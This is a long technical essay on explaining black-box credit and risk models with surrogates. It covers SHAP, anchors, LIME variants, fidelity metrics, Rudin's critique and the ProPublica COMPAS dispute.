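Suppose a black box ignores delinquency. It predicts 0.40 for anyone with high balances and 0.10 for everyone else. High balances are found among 30 per cent of all applicants but 70 per cent of delinquent ones. For an applicant who has both, the contributions are:

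| Replacement for an unknown feature | Starting risk | Delinquency | High balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from all applicants | 0.19 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Values from applicants who share the known features | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Values of a reference applicant with neither problem | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the middle row, delinquency gets a contribution even though the model never uses it. Learning that someone is delinquent makes high balances more likely, so the average prediction rises by 0.12, from 0.19 to 0.31. If the balances are already known, delinquency adds nothing. Its contribution is the average of 0.12 and 0, which is 0.06.

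Researchers call the method in the top row interventional and the one in the middle row conditional. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but approximate it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two generally agree only when the features are independent, and conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

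The better choice depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, and then changed the features of hypothetical applicants following each version's explanations. Changes based on the interventional version lowered predicted risk much more, as expected, because the conditional version can point to features that the model doesn't use. But the interventional version fills in one person's unknown features with another person's values, so it can again produce applicants like the 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

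Lenders who have to give reasons for a refusal may prefer to explain it by comparison with a reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses one the lender would have accepted, so the contributions add up to the gap between the two applicants. The paper also points out that averaging predicted probabilities and averaging log odds generally give different contributions, so the explanation also depends on which scale is used.

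### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the team that had earlier developed LIME, proposes a local explanation that makes clearer which applicants it covers. An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the applicant. When the rule holds, the model's prediction almost always stays the same, whatever her other features are. For a model of Lending Club loans, one anchor was that if the FICO score is 649 or less, the prediction is "bad loan". The method searches for rules that give the model's prediction for at least 95 per cent of the imaginary applicants who satisfy them, and selects the one that covers the most people.

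In simulations on the lending data, anchors correctly predicted the black box's answer for other applicants 97 to 99.7 per cent of the time, depending on the black box, but they applied to only 17 to 29 per cent of applicants. LIME explanations were right 77 to 80 per cent of the time when applied to everyone. This is a harsh test of LIME, whose explanations are meant only for nearby cases, but they don't show which cases count as nearby. Anchors work less well for close decisions. For one prediction that an income model made with 57 per cent probability, the anchor needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

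### Surrogates that bend

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tries to improve the local fit by replacing LIME's straight line with a neural decision tree. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the imaginary cases, rewrites it as a small neural network, and replaces its sharp thresholds with gradual ones. It then adjusts all the thresholds together to match the black box better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested the method on eight datasets, none of them about credit, with a neural network of four hidden layers as the black box.

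The measure of fidelity was R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. Across the eight datasets, R² averaged 0.51 for linear LIME, 0.60 for LIME with an ordinary tree and 0.75 for the new method. On California house prices, linear LIME scored 0.30, LIME with an ordinary tree 0.89 and the new method 0.96. On housing data from Ames, Iowa, linear LIME did best, with 0.87 against 0.71 for the new method.

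The explanations were less stable, however. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability as the similarity between explanations from repeated runs. On images of handwritten digits it fell from 0.98 with linear LIME to 0.82, and on most of the other datasets the fall was small. They argue that some variation doesn't make a method inferior and may even help to find the most faithful explanation. That might be true for an analyst who can compare many runs, but an applicant will normally get the explanation from only one.

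Shrestha and colleagues changed both LIME's surrogate and its sampling. Their surrogate, HF-LIME, is a sum of bent lines, so card balances, for instance, could have no effect up to 80 per cent of the limit and a steep effect above it. They also draw the imaginary cases from a ball around the real one, whereas LIME samples widely and then reweights. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling as HF-LIME but with a straight line, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. Across five datasets, LEMON's typical error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's and HF-LIME's was 65 per cent lower, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling.

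One of the datasets was about credit and had 15 features. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between the surrogate's predicted probability and the black box's, so lower is better:

| Black box | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 0.169 | 0.150 | 0.074 |
| Random forest | 2.9 (default) | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
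| Neural network | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Neural network | 2.9 (default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

At its default width, LIME had an error of 0.650, which is worse than a constant surrogate would do, since one that answered 0.5 for everyone could never be off by more than 0.5. Using a curve instead of a straight line helped a good deal with the forest but hardly at all with the neural network, where even the best surrogate was off by about 0.3 at the default width. The errors at a width of 0.1 are small partly because a black box's predictions can't change much so close to one applicant.

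### What can an applicant learn from one explanation?

A close local fit does not determine how much the applicant can infer about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, starting from what she already knows, for example that the lender uses some kind of decision tree. F is the set of all models consistent with this knowledge. The model's prediction for her narrows F to the models that would have given her the same prediction, and the explanation narrows it further to those that would also have given her the same explanation.

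An explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that it rules out a combination of predictions that the lender's model could have given them before. The definition is this strict because almost any explanation rules out a few odd models. If the explanation is uninformative, the applicant can conclude nothing for certain about those people that she couldn't conclude from her own prediction.

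Whether an explanation passes depends on how complicated the model might be. The results cover gradients (how steeply the prediction changes with each feature at her exact record), interventional SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, which are altered records that would get the opposite decision:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one of limited steepness | a function whose steepness is limited and changes slowly |
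| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP relies on her contributions depending only on the average prediction and on predictions for records that match hers exactly in at least one feature. If features such as income vary continuously, other applicants will almost never match her exactly. A deep enough tree can give each of them a tiny leaf with any prediction and still produce the same explanation for her. Collecting explanations from more applicants doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them. The paper has no separate theorem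 for LIME, which it treats as a variant of the gradient. A wide kernel makes LIME depend on much more than the gradient at one point, so the result applies to LIME only loosely.

Two things limit what this means for lending. Many credit features, such as the number of missed payments, take only a few values, and the paper shows that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid. The definition also requires certainty. A tree with a separate leaf for each applicant is possible, but a bank is unlikely to get one from ordinary training, and Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to later work.

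The positive results are also weak. 400 boosted trees, each three questions deep, can be joined end to end into a single tree at most 1,200 questions deep, so SHAP counts as informative for them. But the proof requires a sample larger than the tree's maximum possible number of leaves, 2¹²⁰⁰. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

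They suggest that lenders add information about how simple or stable the model is. A guarantee that the black box refuses everyone within a stated range of incomes and balances would qualify, because it is an anchor without exceptions. Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors normally don't provide this guarantee, since their method allows exceptions in up to 5 per cent of cases and checks the rule only on a sample.

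## How closely must the surrogate agree with the black box?

An anchor must agree with the black box at a set minimum rate, usually 95 per cent, because the method rejects any rule that falls below it. Most other surrogates have no minimum, so someone has to measure how closely they match the black box and decide whether that is close enough for the purpose. The usual test compares the two models' outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists 34 works under this test.

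### Decisions and scores

If the outputs are decisions, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree:

fidelity = number of cases where g(x) = h(x) ÷ number of all cases

As before, h is the black box and g is the surrogate. Predicted chances of default almost never match exactly, so for these researchers often report R²:

R² = 1 − [sum of (g(x) − h(x))²] ÷ [sum of (h(x) − m)²]

Here m is the black box's average score. R² is negative for a surrogate that does worse than giving everyone that average.

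The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent, and the models score five applicants like this:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 4% | 8% | 9% | 11% | 58% |
| Surrogate | 5% | 9% | 11% | 9% | 57% |

R² is 0.995, but the surrogate and the black box make opposite decisions about C and D, so they agree on only 60 per cent of decisions. R² is so high mainly because E's score is far from the others, and without E it would be 0.62. Conversely, a surrogate that gave 0 per cent to A, B and C and 100 per cent to D and E would match every decision, but its R² would be about −3.9. A lender that wants to explain refusals needs to measure agreement on decisions, while one that sets interest rates by predicted risk needs R².

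A few papers reverse the fidelity scale, so a lower figure means closer agreement. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for example, defines fidelity as the average error.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

If two models agree on most cases, their accuracies can't be far apart:

|accuracy of g − accuracy of h| ≤ 1 − fidelity

To see why, let a be the share of cases that only the black box gets right, and b the share that only the surrogate gets right. On all other cases both are right or both are wrong, so the black box's accuracy minus the surrogate's is a − b. That difference is at most a + b, which is at most 1 − fidelity because the models disagree on every case counted in a or b.

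Craven and Shavlik's results for heart disease fit this. The network was right on 84.5 per cent of test cases and the TREPAN tree on 81.8 per cent, a difference of 2.7 points. Fidelity was 94.1 per cent, which allows a difference of up to 5.9 points. With only two possible answers, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. The cases where only the network was right and those where only the tree was right therefore add up to 5.9 per cent and differ by 2.7 points, which makes them 4.3 and 1.6 per cent. Of the 303 patients, the two models disagreed on about 18, and the network was right about 13 of those.

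The bound is less reassuring when the black box is only slightly better than a simple model. If a bank's random forest is two percentage points more accurate than a scorecard, a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity could be less accurate than the scorecard. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that some surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers matched the networks closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

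Similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time may agree on only 60 per cent of cases if they make their mistakes about different people.

### What one figure can hide

In the invented example from the section on global surrogates, the black box refuses 220 of 1,000 applicants. Tree 1 refuses everyone who is delinquent, and Tree 2 also refuses people who have both high card balances and many recent applications. The table compares them with a "surrogate" that approves everyone:

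| Surrogate | Agreement on all 1,000 | On the 220 refused | On the 780 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 78.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tree 1 | 92.0% | 77.3% | 96.2% |
| Tree 2 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 94.6% |

Tree 2 agrees with the black box slightly more often overall than Tree 1 does. But the people who want an explanation are mostly the ones the lender refused, and for them the difference is large. Tree 1 would approve 50 of the 220 refused applicants, and Tree 2 would approve only 12. Tree 2 agrees with the black box slightly less often than Tree 1 on approved applicants, which matters less if none of them asks for an explanation.

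Overall agreement is also misleading without a baseline. Approving everyone explains nothing, yet it matches the black box 78 per cent of the time, and if the bank refused only 2 per cent of applicants it would match 98 per cent of the time. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, borrows a correction from weather forecasting:

skill = 1 − D(g, h) ÷ D(r, h)

D is the disagreement between two models and r is a trivial reference model. Burger measures disagreement by squared differences between probabilities, but the formula works for decisions too. If the reference model approves everyone, Tree 1 has a skill of 1 − 0.080/0.220 = 0.64 and Tree 2 has 0.75. R² already includes a correction of this kind, with the average score as its reference.

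A lender will often give an applicant one rule rather than the whole tree, so each rule's agreement with the black box matters too. The black box refuses 85 per cent of the people covered by Tree 2's first rule and 76 per cent of those covered by its second, but it approves 98.4 per cent of the rest. The two rules a lender would give as reasons for refusal are therefore the least reliable parts of the tree.

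Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on two kinds of black box, using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. It compared men with women in two of the datasets and racial groups in the other two. The average gap in fidelity between groups reached 7 per cent, and fidelity for the worst-off group was as much as 21 per cent below the overall figure. Training the surrogate with equal weight on each group, or with more weight on groups where its fidelity was low, narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not remove them.

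The gap between a group's fidelity and the overall figure should be read alongside the fidelity of each group. Both trees in the example agree with the black box on 85 per cent of delinquent applicants. On the other applicants, Tree 1 agrees on 93.8 per cent and Tree 2 on 97 per cent. The gap for delinquent applicants is therefore 7 points with Tree 1 and 9.6 with Tree 2, even though Tree 2 agrees with the black box equally often for them and more often for everyone else.

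Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result about using a surrogate to judge whether a black box treats two groups equally, as measured by their refusal rates. The surrogate's gap between the two rates differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups. The errors are signed, so a wrongful refusal cancels a wrongful approval. The black box refuses 85 per cent of delinquent applicants and 6.25 per cent of the others, a gap of 78.75 points. Tree 2 refuses 100 per cent and 6.25 per cent, so it overstates the gap by 15 points. It matches the black box's refusal rate for the second group even though the two disagree about 24 of its members, because 12 errors go each way. If the groups were women and men and the errors made the surrogate understate the gap, the lender would look fairer than it is.

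### Where agreement tends to be worst

Surrogates seem to do worse on the cases that the black box itself gets wrong. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, trained small neural networks on four datasets and measured how often two decision trees agreed with each network. One tree learned from the real outcomes and never saw the network's answers. The other, a simplified version of TREPAN, learned from the network's answers:

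| Dataset | Tree trained on real outcomes | Tree trained on the network's answers | Second tree, where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 94.1% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 93.1% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The striking result for cars probably rests on very few cases, since the percentages in that row look like fractions of 13, but the drop appears in all four datasets. A lender's black box makes some of its errors by refusing people who would have repaid. These people have the best grounds for complaint, but nobody can identify them because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

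The first column is a harder baseline than approving everyone, because two reasonable models of the same outcome will often agree anyway. On the income data, a tree trained without reference to the network agreed with it 94.1 per cent of the time, and training a tree to copy the network raised agreement by less than one percentage point.

Local surrogates have a similar problem close to the case they are supposed to explain. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 locations where it gave the two classes nearly equal probability. For each location, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random points nearby and tested it on another 4,500. The surrogates' skill, measured against a constant prediction, averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 within a short distance of the explained point. At the point itself, the surrogate's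 probability was off by 0.19 on average. The overall figure was good because only 4.3 per cent of the test points fell in the inner region. The data were artificial and the decisions deliberately close, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere, but applicants just above a lender's cut-off are close decisions too.

The test cases also have to be plausible. In another experiment, Burger added random noise to five numerical features from US census records, and 73 per cent of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Fidelity measured on such a sample is mainly the surrogate's agreement with the black box on people who can't exist. LIME's own sampler produced only 0.2 per cent impossible records, but from a different set of features without capital gains or losses.

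### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation used alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, she reasons, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. If people can't tell which ones, they can't trust any of them, and she concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

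*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a formal version of the first step. It measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and shows that any explanation simpler than the model by this measure makes some errors. This is nearly true by definition, since a shorter program that made no errors would itself be the shortest program for the model. The result alone doesn't establish how large the errors must be. It also allows for an exact copy that is simpler than the bank's version of the model, which may be far longer than necessary.

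Exact copies do exist. One of the FICO forests in the section on global surrogates was exactly equivalent to a single, slightly smaller tree. Rudin is right that the original becomes dispensable in this case, because the bank could make its decisions with the tree. Lal and Mithal's method also produces exact copies, by working through a network's weights and turning each neuron into rules. But the copy for the income data has 12,802 rules, and replacing the network with a list that long would help no one. Keeping only the rules that apply to someone in the training data leaves 553, which is still far too many to read, and reduces fidelity to 99.2 per cent.

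So I think the first step of Rudin's argument holds for most black boxes a lender would have reason to keep. The second step is weaker, because a lender can find out which explanations have the wrong output by running each applicant through both models. It can then withhold the surrogate's explanation whenever the two disagree. With Tree 2, 208 of the 220 refused applicants would get an explanation that at least predicts their refusal, and the lender would have to explain the other 12 refusals another way.

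An applicant can partly check whether the surrogate tree agrees with the black box if the lender gives her the tree. She knows her own record and that the lender refused her, so if the tree would approve her, it is wrong about her case. She can't check its predictions for other cases, such as whether she would get the loan if she cleared her arrears. The lender can check that with one more query to the black box. But this compares only the models' outputs, and the surrogate may have reached the same answer using different features, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

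Her last inference, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, depends on why the bank trusted the black box. A bank can test its model's predictions against repayment records without explaining them, and a poor surrogate doesn't change the result of that test. But if the bank relied on the surrogate to show that the model was not doing something absurd or unlawful, a poor surrogate leaves it without that assurance.

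Some philosophers reject the standard of perfect fidelity. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientists distort their models on purpose. A physics student who ignores friction still learns something about falling bodies. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues similarly but adds that users must know where and how the explanation departs from the model. Critics doubt that users do know this. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which disagrees with them, reports their charge that such explanations are "fool's gold" and merely rationalise a model's outputs.

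The condition is reasonable, but a single fidelity figure doesn't meet it. The physics student knows that friction has been left out and roughly when it matters. Someone told only that Tree 2 is 94.6 per cent faithful doesn't know that its mistakes are concentrated among delinquent applicants. Reporting agreement for each rule and each group would supply much of the missing information, but it wouldn't establish how much agreement is enough. Burger offers no universal threshold, since the acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for and what happens if it is wrong.

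### Two tests from November 2026

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared twelve methods for simplifying random forests, measuring agreement on cases that neither the forest nor the surrogate had seen in training. SLIM, the tree with a formula in each leaf, came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 datasets where the forest predicted a number. A single linear formula was among the best three methods on 14 of those 28 datasets but beat SLIM on only three. Where a linear formula does nearly as well, they recommend it because one set of weights is easier to interpret than several.

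On the 39 datasets where the forest predicted a class, inTrees, the rule-extraction method that uses real outcomes, had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. This is odd because inTrees doesn't aim to match the forest's predictions, but it fits Lal and Mithal's finding that models of the same outcome agree anyway. An ordinary tree trained on real outcomes also had one of the two best average ranks in the paper's simulations of classification. However, the main results are all ranks, so even the best of the twelve surrogates may match the forest poorly.

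Liu and Yang (2026) report actual errors in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict either death or "death or dependency" within six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 32 models. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every model three times. It could send queries and run calculations but could not see inside the models, and nobody told it that some of them contained planted flaws. In each audit, it had to write a surrogate formula and list any problems it found.

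For comparison, the researchers fitted a simpler formula of the kind an analyst might use:

| | Language model | Analyst's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average R² | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Average error in log odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Typical number of terms | 128 | 42 |

If the black box predicts a 20 per cent risk, a surrogate whose log odds are 0.126 too high predicts 22.1 per cent, and one whose log odds are 0.186 too high predicts 23.1 per cent. Both are close enough for many purposes. The errors were largest for neural networks, where the language model's surrogates had an average error of 0.269. Access to the weights of two of the networks barely helped, raising R² from 0.947 to 0.951. The language model's surrogates were closer to the black box partly because they were three times as long, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not read one at a glance.

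A surrogate can agree closely with the black box on average and still miss a planted flaw. For one type of flaw, the researchers lowered the log odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6 to 13 per cent of patients, which turns a 20 per cent risk into about 8 per cent. A surrogate that missed this change but was otherwise perfect would have an average error of only 0.06 to 0.13 in log odds, no worse than the language model's actual average. The other flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

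The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It found 23 of the 24 flaws every time and missed the other, the smallest of the reversals, every time. A purpose-built script found all 24, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find a kind that the prompt didn't name.

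It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the models, 60 per cent failed. Most of the failures described a real feature of the model that was too small to pass the check, typically a small step in a tree-based model. About 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. The planted flaw was at the top of the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, which makes the false alarms easier to tolerate. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each reported problem before a person reads it, which requires more queries but no data on patient outcomes.

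## Does a surrogate that matches the outputs use the same reasons?

A model's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, and its computation is the steps and features it uses to produce that output. Fidelity measures only how closely the surrogate's behaviour matches the black box's, usually on just a sample of applicants, so even a perfect match doesn't show that the two models use the same computation.

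Suppose a black box refuses every applicant with a late fee on her latest card statement and approves everyone else. It doesn't use delinquency at all. Among the lender's last 1,000 applicants, the 200 with a late fee happen to be the same 200 who are delinquent. If an analyst trains a small decision tree to reproduce the black box's decisions on these applicants, late fees and delinquency each separate refusals from approvals perfectly. The tree may split on delinquency only because that column comes first in the file.

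| Applicants | Late fee | Delinquent | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 in the file | No | No | Approve | Approve |
| 200 in the file | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| None in the file (the card issuer waived the fee) | No | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| None in the file (the card issuer charged a fee by mistake) | Yes | No | Refuse | Approve |

The surrogate's fidelity is 100 per cent, but the only feature it uses is one that the black box never uses. An analyst who can query the black box could discover the error immediately by testing the invented applicants in the last two rows. TREPAN would create many such applicants because it draws each feature separately, which breaks up the correlations that hide which feature the model uses. An outsider who has only a list of past applicants and their scores can't test invented applicants.

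Even querying a model on every possible input would show only which features affect the output, not the steps the model takes to compute it. For instance, Vidal and colleagues computed trees that match forests on every input but take different steps. An applicant has little reason to care about this difference, since no change to her record would make the tree and the forest give different outputs. A programmer looking for a fault in the forest might care a great deal.

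### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The best-known dispute over this problem is about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of rearrest. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters couldn't query the model, which belongs to the company Northpointe. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they used a public-records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records.

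ProPublica then fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had given each one a low score (1 to 4) or a medium or high one (5 to 10). The features were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended in the next two years. This regression is a global surrogate, although ProPublica didn't use the term. The main finding was that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with the other features held equal.

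The 45 per cent figure applies to the regression's baseline defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. The published coefficients give him a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is black. With five prior offences, the chance is 45 per cent for the white defendant and 57 per cent for the black defendant, so the black defendant is 26 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

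Rudin objects that a surrogate containing race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could match such a model fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw that criminologists had already found in ProPublica's analysis, and cites *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp.

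ProPublica's regression contains a clear example of what she means. The coefficient for reoffending in the next two years is 0.686, larger than the 0.477 for being black. COMPAS can't have used that feature, because it calculated the scores before the two years began. The coefficient probably stands in for questionnaire answers that raised the score and predicted reoffending, but that ProPublica didn't have. The race coefficient could have arisen the same way.

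ProPublica's original article, *Machine Bias*, reports that race is not among the 137 questions from which Northpointe derives its scores. When Northpointe criticised the regression, ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the purpose was to look for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors. Black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics, and the listed factors couldn't account for the gap. The regression supports this claim about the scores' behaviour for the features ProPublica had. Much of the dispute comes from the word "depend". A score can depend on race statistically, differing between otherwise similar people of different races, even if no step in its calculation uses race.

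ProPublica also compared error rates without using a surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. These error rates don't show which inputs COMPAS uses either. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by that measure.

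### What later analyses found

Rudin, Wang and Coker also tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. According to its documentation, the score is a weighted sum that is linear in age. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to someone with no criminal history and no other risk factors. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line, but the line they form bends. In the reconstruction, each extra year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

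Rudin and colleagues therefore object that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age. The published regression actually uses three age bands, but these are too coarse. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall in the same band, although the reconstructed age term differs by 0.74 between them. If black defendants tend to be younger within a band, the race coefficient will include part of the effect of age.

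They then subtracted the age term from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race lowered the typical error by only 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, for example from 0.572 to 0.562 for the linear model. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

However, a small gain in fit doesn't rule out a noticeable gap between groups. If race simply shifts the score by a constant and about half the defendants are black, the linear model's improvement implies a shift of at least 0.2 points, roughly the effect of four years of age for a young defendant. The reconstruction is also incomplete, since Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers on work, education or drug use. Their models explained the rest of the score poorly, and they say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify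 their hypotheses.

Northpointe answered that its guide for practitioners was an informal description and that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age. They also credit ProPublica for publishing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaws in its analysis.

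Instead of fitting one surrogate, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers every model in a flexible family that predicts the COMPAS violence score nearly as well as a reference model. For each group of features, it finds the most and the least that any of these models relies on the group. Reliance is a ratio:

reliance = error after shuffling the group's values among defendants ÷ original error

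A model that ignores a set of features has a reliance of 1 on them. Across the good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and the felony indicator ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So some good surrogates for COMPAS use race and sex a little, and others don't use them at all. The paper concludes that race and sex play anywhere from no role to a modest role in the COMPAS scores, directly or through proxies. This conclusion assumes that the family includes a model that relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

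*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) also sets out to test ProPublica's conclusion and finds good models that don't rely on race. But these models predict whether people reoffend rather than their COMPAS scores, so they are weaker evidence about COMPAS.

### When a surrogate finds the right features

Surrogates sometimes identify the features that a black box uses. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) tested this on models whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for the risk that someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops and fitted a readable surrogate to the scores. The surrogate gave those three circumstances weights of 3, 1 and 1, and every other feature zero.

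A harder test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, and the police said the score used only eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and practically none to the others, which included race and sex. The other eight helped predict actual shootings, so they weren't useless features that any model would have ignored.

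In both cases the data contained everything the black box read, and no ignored feature was a perfect copy of a used one. Neither condition is safe to assume for COMPAS. No surrogate that Tan and colleagues tried, including a random forest, had a typical error much below 2 on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the data barely reduced the error. They also trained a second model to predict actual reoffending from the same data, and it and the surrogate tended to make large errors about the same people. This would happen if the data lacked something that affects both the COMPAS score and the chance of reoffending.

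The same check on Lending Club, the online lender, gave no sign that important features were missing. That makes a surrogate of its risk scores more believable, but the check can't detect a missing feature that the lender used if that feature doesn't help to predict default.

### What the race coefficient does show

ProPublica's regression does show that, among people in Broward County with the same recorded characteristics, black defendants more often got a medium or high score. That pattern may be unfair whatever produces it. One COMPAS question asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues worry that the score may depend more on questions like this than on past crimes. If so, two people with the same criminal record could get different scores because one of them is poorer, and this could disadvantage black defendants more.

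Tan and colleagues recommend including race in a surrogate even when the black box doesn't read it. In their example, a credit model that is not allowed to use race can still learn racial bias through features such as income and education if past decisions or outcomes in the training data reflect discrimination. The bias is then spread over many features and hard to see, but a surrogate that includes race can collect it in one term.

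If that term is flat and the surrogate is otherwise close, there is probably no such pattern to worry about. A term that isn't flat doesn't show the cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A lender whose model uses race as an input can delete that feature. But if the gap comes from income, deleting race changes nothing, and the lender has to decide whether income predicts default well enough to justify the gap.

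### Different reasons for the same credit score

Lenders in the United States commonly give refused applicants a few "reason codes", such as "number of collections" (debts passed to a collector). In the conference paper *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared the codes from a neural network with those from a simpler proxy model, a logistic regression. Both models used the same 30 features to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 120 days behind within two years. The network was constrained so that each feature could move the score in only one direction.

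For the regression, the codes come from a simple calculation:

points lost on a feature = coefficient × (best possible value − applicant's value)

The proxy's reasons are the features that lose an applicant the most points, in order. The network's reasons are calculated directly from the network. The two lists of top reasons differed for 95 per cent of the consumers. For one woman, the top reason was the number of collections according to the network, but her use of available credit on bank cards according to the proxy. Card use wasn't among the network's top four reasons, so paying down her cards might have done little for her score.

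The 95 per cent figure overstates how different the advice would be, because any change in the order of the reasons counts as a mismatch. Separate columns in the data can also record nearly the same fact about a consumer. For one consumer, the two lists had no code in common, but the network's first reason was how often she had been 30 days late, and the proxy's list included the number of accounts on which she was 30 days late.

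The proxy also matched the network's scores poorly. Consumers who scored 400 on the network scored anywhere from 348 to 563 on the proxy. McBurnett and colleagues describe the proxy as a regression that estimates the probability of default, which suggests that they fitted it to repayment records and not to the network's scores. In that case it isn't a surrogate in the strict sense, and one trained on the scores might have matched them more closely. The researchers also work for Equifax, the credit bureau that sells this type of constrained network, and they conclude that lenders should use it instead of a proxy. The study is good evidence that two models with the same features and purpose can give an applicant different reasons, but much weaker evidence of how often a high-fidelity surrogate would do so.

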